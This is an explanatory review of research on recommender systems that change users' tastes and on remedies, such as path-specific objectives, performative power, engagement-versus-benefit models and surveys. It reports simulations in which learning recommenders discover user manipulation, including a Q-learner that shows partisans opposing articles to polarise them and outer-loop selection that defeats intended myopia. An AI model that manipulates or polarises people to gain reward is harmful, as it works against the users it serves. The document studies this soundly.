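Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, or the short way if the person has already fallen in.

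Designers have to estimate what would have happened by default. They can simulate a default policy (such as random recommendations), write a rule for how tastes drift on their own, or freeze tastes as they are now. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot provide this estimate. For example, nobody can observe how long Ana would watch her fifth episode of B with the tastes she would have developed by watching A.

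The remedy also needs the delicate part to be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many sides, but they add that the content that most interests a user, given her present views, might incidentally radicalise her. In their simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it.

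### Armstrong's proposal and its limits

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues made a related proposal for systems that learn what to pursue while they are acting. Because such a system could influence what it learns, they required that its actions not influence the learning process. They suggested a reward that depends on what would have happened if the system had not acted. In Ana's case, this means scoring videos by the tastes she would have had without the recommender.

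This might not stop the recommender from changing her opinions. Suppose that the original Ana would watch one cookery series for 10 minutes and another for 9, and that the host of the first wins viewers over to a fad diet. The recommender picks the first series because of her original tastes, and does the same for a million viewers like her. They all move towards the diet, although their conversion adds nothing to the score. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with identifying the general problem in 2021, which is that a system may systematically influence people's state without any incentive to do so when that state and the reward are statistically related.

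The catalogue can cause the same problem. If every available video on a subject pushes viewers in one direction, no scoring rule that has to pick one of them can prevent that.

Ana's original tastes are also hard to estimate, because most of the platform's data about her comes from clicks she made after earlier recommendations. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model to predict how each post would do if the system offered it on its own. That would keep the effect of earlier posts out of the prediction, but the usable data might amount to one post per user, and a platform would have to discard most of its logs.

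These remedies stop a recommender from giving up watch time now in order to change Ana. They don't prevent changes that result from showing her the videos she would have watched longest anyway.

### How far a platform can move people

An incentive matters only if the platform is able to act on it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of that ability:

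P = sup over f in F of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of actions considered, z(u) is some current data about user u, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the platform took action f, and dist measures the difference between them. "Sup" means that P is essentially the largest average effect that any action in F would have.

Let z(u) be the number of minutes that a user like Ana would watch an episode of B, and let p = 0.1. If the platform currently shows A and its only alternative is to show B once, its performative power is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 minutes. If it can show B ten times, with the same catalogue, about 65% of users acquire the taste and its performative power is about 4.6 minutes.

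Hardt and colleagues use P to limit what a platform can gain from steering. Let θ_SL be the model that does best on existing data and θ_PO the model that does best once people's reactions count. Then

Risk(θ_SL) ≤ Risk(θ_PO) + 4LP

where Risk is the model's error after launch and L is how sharply that error can change when people's data change. If P is close to zero, a platform that ignores its influence on people does almost as well as one that exploits it. A large P doesn't guarantee a gain, since the platform may be able to move people only in ways that don't help it.

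They also show how to get a lower bound on P from existing research. An earlier study of search advertising found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per impression, or 21% of the second slot's click rate. This is good evidence that order affects what people click on, but not that it changes what they want, because a person can click on the top advertisement all year without her tastes changing. To measure power over preferences, a researcher would have to define z(u) as a measure of preferences.

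In one stylised model, competition between two firms that offer perfect substitutes reduces each firm's power to zero. The model describes people who adjust themselves to win a firm's approval, as creators might adjust their videos, so it applies less directly to viewers. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power and harm are different, and that inferring one from the other takes further argument.

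### Would the gain be large enough to matter?

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that today's recommenders gain anything by changing people. They might argue that changing what somebody wants is hard, so any gain would be too small to detect among random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like.

The point about existing tastes is partly right. If Ana would at first watch B for only 2 minutes, opening with it gives up 8 minutes of viewing rather than 2, and the threshold for ten episodes rises from 0.044 to about 0.18. But a recommender can gain both from learning Ana's tastes and from changing them. Once it has learned them well, it has little left to gain from learning them better, and even a small gain from changing them may be worth having.

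Noise is a weaker objection for a large platform. With p = 0.1 and ten episodes, opening with B adds 2.5 minutes to a 100-minute session. If session lengths have a standard deviation of an hour, an experiment with about 9,000 sessions in each group would usually detect the difference. With p = 0.05 the gain is only 0.25 minutes and each group needs about 900,000 sessions, which a platform with hundreds of millions of users can still manage. Finding the right video is harder, because testing a million videos one at a time would take some 18 billion sessions even for the larger effect. A model that pools data from similar videos would need far fewer.

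The bound from Hardt and colleagues partly supports the sceptic, since it implies that the platform gains little where performative power is small. But some users can change a lot even when the platform gains little. When p = 0.05, the platform gains 0.25% in viewing time, while one viewer in twenty acquires a lasting new taste. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that changing users explains much of a platform's revenue, but it is weak evidence that few users change.

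### Supervised learning on past sessions

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict recorded outcomes, can exploit such a gain without reinforcement learning if the outcome covers what happened after the click. Suppose a model is trained to predict the length of the whole session from its opening episode. With p = 0.1, ten-episode sessions that opened with B average 102.5 minutes and those that opened with A average 100, so a recommender that picks the episode with the highest prediction opens with B. It does this without a plan or any representation of Ana's taste. A model trained to predict minutes on the opening episode alone would favour A.

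As with reinforcement learning from old logs, this works only if the earlier recommender kept showing B to viewers who had acquired the taste. If it always switched back to A after opening with B, those sessions average 98 minutes.

Past sessions can also make a series seem to hook people when it only attracts people who were going to stay anyway. If B changes nobody but is popular with insomniacs, who watch for hours whatever is on, the model will attribute their long sessions to B, and the platform may promote it to everyone. An outsider who saw the same logs could also wrongly conclude that B hooks people.

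Hardt and colleagues class training on past data as learning, and choosing a model through randomised experiments as a way of steering. Predicting whole sessions makes that distinction less clear, because the past data already include each opening video's effect on the rest of the session. Under their classification, a company that uses A/B tests to choose among myopic rankers is steering its users, even though each ranker only learns.

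Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, point out that common recommender designs treat viewers' preferences as fixed. In their example, a viewer's attention span changes with what she watches. At each step, her attention becomes half its previous value plus the quality of the video, and her watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. A model that treats her attention as fixed predicts that doubling the quality will double watch time to 4. It does at first, but her attention then grows and watch time settles at 8. The platform gains here by changing its user in a way that few people would object to.

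### Which changes are wrongful?

A recommender that opens with series B looks manipulative if B consists of conspiracy theories, but it looks like a good teacher if B teaches the guitar and Ana needs to get through one awkward lesson before she enjoys it. The numbers are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which changes are wrong.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with the example of Bob, who rates conspiracy content at −100 before it converts him and at 100 afterwards. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing him this content three times, so it converts him. Bob would originally want the system never to show him such content, but once converted he would want it always to. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each.

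| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards moving her to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| The user's at the start | Can lock her into old preferences |
| The user's as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
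| The user's at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The user's about the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the user could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Even a system that judges outcomes by the user's initial preferences may change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy.

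The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ ranges over all the sets of preferences the user could come to have, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making it worse for another. Guitar lessons pass if both the beginner and the later enthusiast would rather have them than not. Bob's conversion fails, because the original Bob objects. The rule is attractive for its caution, but it gives every possible self a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce.

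Another approach is to ask people which preferences they would like to have. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin propose this in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, arguing that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, Ana may enjoy celebrity gossip but wish she didn't, or she may want to come to like something she currently doesn't, such as mushrooms. On this view, a recommender can wrong her by giving her a taste she didn't want or by keeping her from developing one she did want.

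People also care about how they change. Ana might be glad if good documentaries made her more interested in politics, but object if a month of videos chosen to make her angry had the same effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change her and ask her permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This handles the guitar and the conspiracy theories better than any rule in the table, since Ana can accept one and refuse the other. However, the recommender would have to predict changes that researchers can barely measure.

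Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no explicit place for meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could set out to change a user's meta-preferences and then obtain consent for everything else. A platform could guard against this by relying on what Ana said she wanted before she ever used the app, but that would hold her to her earlier views even if she had changed her mind for good reasons.

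## Theory: why engagement and user benefit come apart

A recommender can serve Ana badly even if her tastes never change and the system never plans ahead. Suppose a party host puts a bowl of crisps in front of her. She empties it without thinking, and he refills it, assuming she ate them because she wanted them. He means well, and he hasn't changed her taste for crisps. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to argue that platforms make the same mistake. In their model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from mistaking what people do for what they want.

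### Two selves and one feed

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. If an item hooks Ana's impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as her real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

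| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v̄ (value) | Average benefit of an item to the reflective self, while she still wants to watch |
| W | Benefit she would get from spending the same time elsewhere |
| q (span) | Probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p (moreishness) | Probability that an item hooks the impulsive self |

While Ana still wants to watch, she gains v̄ − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, she stays only as long as each item hooks her. That phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

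benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app. Moreishness therefore lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. Let W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9, and compare two changes that a platform might make to its feed:

| Feed | Videos per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5) | 11 | 9 |
| More moreish (p = 0.9) | 19 | 1 |
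| Longer span (q ≈ 0.944, p = 0.5) | 19 | 17 |

An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both changes, eight more videos per session, although one nearly doubles Ana's benefit and the other removes almost all of it. If the platform kept raising p, her sessions would reach 20 videos at p ≈ 0.909, where her benefit is zero. Beyond that, she would stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, and they connect it with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

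Their main result covers any range of content. If the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than some other available content, then it is either more moreish or has a longer span and lower value. The second case can arise even for a user with perfect self-control. Suppose Ana wants to learn to make bread and has p = 0, so she never watches a video against her better judgement. A good course with v̄ = 2 and q = 0.9 keeps her for 10 videos and brings a benefit of 10. A padded course with v̄ = 1.2 and q = 0.95 keeps her for 20 videos and brings a benefit of 4. A recommender that maximises session length gives her the padded course.

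Moreishness is not always bad either, because gripping videos are often more enjoyable. If value rises with moreishness as v̄ = 2 + p, Ana's benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p ≈ 0.68. Beyond that point her benefit falls, while her sessions keep lengthening until p ≈ 0.95. If nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

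Whether engagement is a good guide therefore depends on the catalogue. The platform cannot observe p, q or v̄, but it can ask users about them. It could tell the two feeds apart by surveying Ana after each session, because longer sessions are worth more to her with the original feed, whereas with the more moreish feed a session is worth 1 on average whether it lasts five videos or fifty. The platform could also ask how much she meant to watch, which with the more moreish feed would be 10 videos out of 19. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, since people who never open the app have none.

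The same design feature can help or hurt depending on the content around it. Suppose one item in ten, on average, is a reminder to take a break, which has no value to Ana, never draws her into watching more and never leaves her satisfied. The reminders raise her benefit from 1 to about 4.6 with the more moreish feed, but lower it from 9 to about 8.1 with the original feed because there was little unwanted viewing to prevent.

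The model assumes that Ana correctly predicts how worthwhile a visit will be, so on average she never loses by opening the app. This assumption favours platforms, because people who misjudge a visit's worth could do worse. Only data can show how often long sessions are bad for users, and researchers have since measured a gap between engagement and user benefit on Twitter.

### What it costs a user to steer

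Ana could try to correct the recommender by refusing videos she would regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to start an item and her impulsive self determines how long she stays. There are two kinds of item, such as gossip and documentaries. Gossip holds everyone for longer, but Ana gets more out of documentaries. The recommender maximises engagement and infers from her refusals what kind of user she is. Most other users like gossip best, so it offers her gossip first.

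Suppose a documentary is worth 10 to Ana and gossip is worth 8. Let γ now be Ana's own discount factor, not the recommender's. If she always accepts gossip, the total is worth 8/(1 − γ) to her. If she refuses it once, she gets nothing now but documentaries from then on, worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better when γ > 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here must exceed five items. In general it must exceed

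r_d / (r_d − r_g)

where r_d and r_g are the rewards from documentaries and gossip. If Ana's horizon is shorter, she accepts gossip every time and loses 2 per item for as long as she uses the app. If gossip were worth 9.5 to her, she would need a horizon of 20 items, though she would then lose only 0.5 each time. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when it matters least.

A small button that signals disinterest reduces what Ana gives up in the first step. Suppose gossip holds her twice as long as documentaries do, and pressing the button takes her almost no effort. She can now press it and still accept gossip just under half the time, so the first step brings her about 4 instead of 0. The threshold for γ falls to two-thirds, and the horizon she needs falls from five items to three. If the effort of pressing the button reduced her payoff by 1, the first step would bring her 3.5.

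The button works by identifying Ana as someone who will refuse gossip often enough that showing her documentaries produces more engagement. If she pressed it but kept watching gossip whenever it appeared, the button would fail, because this recommender optimises only for engagement and would get more of it by showing her gossip anyway.

Shirali assumes that the recommender already knows how each type of user behaves and that Ana knows what each item is worth to her. Both assumptions probably make steering look easier than it is. Much of Ana's difficulty arises because too few other users share her interests. If enough did, the recommender would offer documentaries from the start and she would not need to steer it.

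### Can preference satisfaction justify recommenders?

People who build recommenders usually justify them by saying that they estimate what users prefer and provide it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this justification is defective. The justification judges recommendations by their effect on people's welfare, and measures welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. It therefore needs an account of how choices reveal preferences and of which preferences bear on welfare. They find no coherent account of either in most research on recommenders, only vague appeals to economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

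People can choose something they don't prefer, as with the crisps, and prefer something that would make them worse off, as with the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Researchers still hold the view that Khosrowi and Beck are criticising. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction.

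The best reply is that a recommender, like a librarian, can be useful without a theory of welfare. It only has to do better than the alternatives, and most people would surely rather have YouTube's suggestions than videos picked at random. A defender could add that engagement is a good guide to user benefit under certain conditions, as Kleinberg and colleagues prove.

This reply justifies having recommenders at all, but it gives little support to the way companies improve them. A company that keeps whichever version raises watch time by 1% assumes that users are better off with that version, and the two 19-video feeds show how badly this assumption can fail. Anyone who argues that engagement is a good guide under certain conditions also has to show that those conditions hold. That requires a measure of benefit other than behaviour and a reason to trust it, which is roughly what Khosrowi and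 Beck ask for.

Others would replace the justification. *From Engagement to Empowerment* proposes the capability approach, which judges a system by what it enables people to do and be. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) want designers to adopt an explicit notion of social welfare. Either approach would at least make the designers' values visible, but somebody would still have to choose those values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that even if users vote on what a recommender should pursue, somebody decides what goes on the ballot. Users may also misstate their preferences to get better recommendations for themselves.

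### What platforms have used instead

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of the alternatives. It summarises a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven platforms. Many of its claims rest on what participants said or on leaked company documents, so outsiders cannot check them fully.

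Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported that predicted and actual answers typically had a weak correlation of about 0.2. If the relationship is linear, posts with predicted scores three standard deviations above average will have actual scores only 0.6 standard deviations above average, on average. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

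Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four, which is why YouTube has offered mostly superlatives as options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can exploit this sensitivity. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

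Explicit ratings have a different weakness. Even when people rate honestly, the system can serve some of them badly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a recommender allowed some error in fitting the ratings can give majority users their favourites while giving minority users merely popular items. Haupt (2025) finds a similar problem in noisy measurements of preferences. Noise that affects both groups symmetrically makes recommendations more concentrated and welfare more unequal.

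Quality signals score an item for properties such as clickbait or toxicity, regardless of who is viewing it. Using them in ranking seems to reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook instead removed many quality signals from some users' ranking, those users' impressions were about 0.4% higher after a month, but their activity was lower after two years.

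These results are good evidence that short tests of engagement mislead companies about long-term engagement, but weaker evidence about user benefit. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, Ana keeps coming back whether a session is worth 9 or 1 to her, so retention shows only that she expects some benefit.

Some platforms also favour items that appeal to people who usually disagree. In 2020, an internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Facebook has also tried something close to Shirali's button. It trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, so a small minority of users supplied most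 of the information.

Changes to ranking have hardly affected broader measures of how people feel. Facebook's 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users who had gone six months without it. Ranking may matter little to well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues caution that such experiments miss effects on publishers, and an average can hide a large effect on a few people, such as the effect of diet videos on somebody with an eating disorder.

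Newer evidence from outside the platforms suggests that benefit is harder to measure than to optimise. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, elicited people's preferences and then gave them choices through personalised recommenders. When the algorithm optimised only for their utility, they chose options with higher expected value. A platform does not start with people's preferences, and what they want from an evening of videos is much harder to elicit than what they want in a controlled choice task.

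### Could a replacement do worse?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this whole line of work in a discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay. He argued that it is very hard to know whether a change will do good or harm unless the designer starts from a specific problem. He also saw no reason for altruistic outsiders to expect to do better than company staff, unless the companies' incentives lead them away from what is good.

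Ivan Vendrov replied that some changes would probably be hugely positive even if recommenders caused no particular problem. Platforms could optimise for what people consider worthwhile when they look back and reflect, let users say in ordinary language what they want, and let researchers study the systems' internals. He expected these changes to help directly and to teach designers how people and AI systems can work well together.

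Shah answered with stories of how each could go wrong. If a company collected as many reflective judgements as it could afford and trained a model to predict them, the model might learn that encouraging people to do what they want is good. It might then give high scores to harmful content unlike anything in its training data, such as posts encouraging suicide. The people who supplied the judgements might be unrepresentative, so the feed would remove "mindless fun" for everyone who wanted it. Or people might be bad at such judgements and reject all their unvirtuous fun, then quit the app because it had become dull. Users given a plain-language interface might ask for examples of how terrible their opponents are and become more polarised. Outsiders able to inspect the recommender's internals might find biases that forced the company to abandon it, leaving everyone worse off.

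Shah offered these as possibilities, not predictions. A faulty model of people's judgements is most dangerous when it replaces engagement entirely. Platforms have generally added predicted survey answers as one term among many, which limits both the damage from a mistake and the benefit. Unrepresentative judgements are harder to guard against, since the proofs about ratings show that a minority can lose out even when everybody answers honestly. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, favour designing recommenders with the people who use them, which could reveal such losses but would not settle whose preferences should prevail.

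Another obstacle to plain-language controls is that few people may use them. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) explores using written statements instead of ratings and views, on the ground that people form preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves. But participants in the workshop doubted that many users would write full sentences when so few use the simpler controls they already have.

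Shah was also sceptical of rewarding content that bridges divides. He pointed out that current affairs almost always divide people, so such a system might stop recommending news and leave the public ignorant. Facebook's finding about comments doesn't rule this out, because comments can become more civil while the system recommends less news.

His scenarios make a strong case against replacing engagement wholesale with an untested measure, but a weaker one for leaving it alone, since people also chose engagement as an objective and set its weights. A platform can also meet his demand for a specific problem. If Ana says she meant to watch 10 videos and she watched 19, the platform can make the feed less moreish for a random group of users like her. It can then check whether they stop watching the unwanted videos but still watch the ones they wanted, and whether people who came for mindless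 fun still enjoy the feed.

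## Experiments with simulated users

The calculations about Ana's two series show that a recommender can gain by changing its user. They don't show whether a learning algorithm would discover this without an equation for how she changes, which it isn't given in practice. Researchers can test this in a simulation by writing a rule for how artificial users change, withholding it from the algorithm and seeing which policy the algorithm learns. If the algorithm learns to gain by changing these users, that shows it can exploit users who follow the rule, but doesn't show that real people follow it.

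### Changes in a learner's own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Users might become easier to predict because their tastes change or because the unpredictable ones leave. For example, a feed that drives away everyone except cricket fans will predict clicks very well, even though the fans' tastes haven't changed.

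The shifts a learner causes can be welcome. For example, a working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the predicted crash. Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner that is supposed to ignore the gains from causing such shifts will pursue them anyway. They made the tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly take any opportunity it could detect.

In one test, the learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

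| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the learner's reward now and subtracts 1 at the next step. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, even though this yields −0.5 per step and always cooperating would yield 0. Cooperating is like opening with series B, because the learner accepts less now to get more later. Cooperating counts as failing the test because the researchers intended the learner to care only about the present step.

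Learners trained individually with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. Adding an outer loop called population-based training changed the result. It runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at regular intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each one's own training still gave no weight to future rewards.

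The table shows how this can happen. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 0.5 once and −0.5 at every later step. The outer loop may copy it at first, but will soon overwrite it with a copy of a cooperator that gets 0. Selection acts on scores that already include the effects of earlier choices, so it can favour a policy that gives up immediate reward for later reward, even if no individual learner does.

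A second test produced the same pattern in supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers, and guessing 0 for both minimises its current expected error. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next error. Learners trained alone guessed 0, while those in large populations often guessed above 0.5.

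Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs in this setup. A learner usually repeats its last action, so it mostly records the results of cooperating when it has just cooperated and rewards are high. The result depended on special starting conditions, including an invented memory of having defected once. Without them the learner always defected, so this is weak evidence about Q-learning in general.

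The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to the next learner in that copy. In Ana's case, one ranker would open with series B and a different ranker would get the longer viewing times. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of individually trained learners, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step.

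### Accuracy and drift in a toy news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built a small news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the click. After each step, users of the type that arrived become a little more interested in the type of article that was on top. They also become more loyal to the service the more that article interests them, which makes their type more likely to appear again.

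Under the loyalty rule, each visit adds 0.03 times a user type's interest in the articles it sees to that type's loyalty score, and its chance of appearing grows exponentially with the score. If one type's interest is 0.9 and another's is 0.3, the first is about six times as likely to appear as the second after a hundred visits each. In the experiments, the audience typically ended up as a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

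The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained in parallel with and without the outer loop, which selected for accurate predictions every ten steps. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with the outer loop, the audience and its interests changed faster, and users' interests drifted further overall. Higher accuracy might itself cause more drift, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. The outer loop caused more drift only above about 60% accuracy, and less below that. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its effects on users.

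Context swapping did not work here. It made little difference to the drift under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The 20 copies began with identical audiences, but the audiences diverged, so a policy that suited one copy might not suit the next. This is a serious weakness, because audiences on real platforms differ too.

A company that keeps whichever ranker wins its A/B tests runs a similar outer loop. Moving each user to a different ranker at every session would reduce what a ranker gains by changing its users. The comparison has limits, because the failures in the simple tests needed large populations and frequent replacement, and a company tests far fewer versions far more slowly.

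### A political feed with three sources

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a long-horizon recommender would learn to polarise people. For each recommendation, their system can only choose between an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It makes 30 recommendations in a row and gets one point for each click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Three probabilities describe each simulated user, one for clicking on an article from each type of source. For instance, a strongly left-wing user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other.

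The users change by a single rule. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, her probability of clicking on her own side's articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They describe their version as greatly simplified.

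Suppose that each opposing article raises the left-wing user's click probability by exactly 10%. Showing her only left-wing articles yields 12 expected clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles first yields only 0.7 expected clicks from those seven, but raises her click probability to the ceiling, so the remaining 23 articles yield about 17 and the total is about 18. The first opposing article increases the expected total only if it raises her click probability by more than about 2.6%. With a weaker effect, the same algorithm would gain no clicks by showing her any opposing articles.

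Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles during the first quarter of the episode, which let it identify their side. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to the users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

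The policy was therefore targeted, even though the recommender had no record of users' opinions, only of how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on. Opposing articles had no effect on the centrist user, and the recommender showed this user what they already preferred. This is good evidence that the strange sequence shown to partisans depended on the polarisation rule.

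The experiments show less clearly how much the manipulation increased rewards. A crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on the harmful policy when a less harmful one did about as well. But the crude policy also polarised users by accident, since about a third of the random articles it showed a partisan came from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the gain from polarising users systematically.

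Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning that stores a separate value for every situation, because it provably converges to the best policy. Their experiment thus confirms that polarising users is an excellent policy in this small simulation. It is weak evidence on whether the neural networks that companies use would find that policy among millions of items, with noisy logs and users who can leave. They asked for replications with such networks, more varied users and longer episodes, but there seem to be no direct replications from 2025 or 2026.

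In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users whose beliefs lie on a continuous political scale. Content can pull users towards its position or push them away. Sparr trained some recommenders with rewards designed to encourage polarisation or depolarisation. These experiments address deliberate misuse by whoever sets the reward, which is a different danger from a system that learns to polarise people because doing so gets more clicks. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future systems and does not claim that platforms do this now.

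### Estimating preference shifts from logs

Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to use logs to predict, before launch, how a new recommender will change people. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

In the simulations, each preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. All users start with preferences near 130°. Most of them choose items they like, with some randomness that depends on where their preferences lie. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences are around 80° than elsewhere nearby, and more predictable still around 270°.

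The simulation incorporates Russell's argument. If a slate contains an even spread of content, a user at 80° gets an average value of about 0.45 from her choice, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86 because the user at 270° more reliably picks what she likes. A recommender that counts value as engagement can therefore gain by moving users to 270°. It can move them because users expect future slates to resemble the present one and tend to move towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy.

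The recommender chooses among six kinds of slate, each concentrated on a different part of the circle. Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic policy (γ = 0) and a long-horizon policy (γ = 0.99) with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The long-horizon policy gathered users tightly in one region far from where they had started. The myopic policy moved them in the same direction but less strongly, although its objective did not favour any future set of preferences over another.

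A neural network was trained to predict shifts in users' preferences from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices, without data on anyone's preferences. The network estimates what a user currently likes by finding preferences that would explain her next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program uses it to generate a slate, simulates the user's choice, adds both to her history and repeats. In these tests, the estimates of users' preferences were nearly as good as those from a method that was given the true rule for how preferences change.

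The method requires a known link between preferences and choices. If Ana clicks on a political video, she may like politics or she may be choosing almost at random, and we cannot tell which from the click alone. The estimates were still good when the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate version of this link, but larger errors made the estimates worse.

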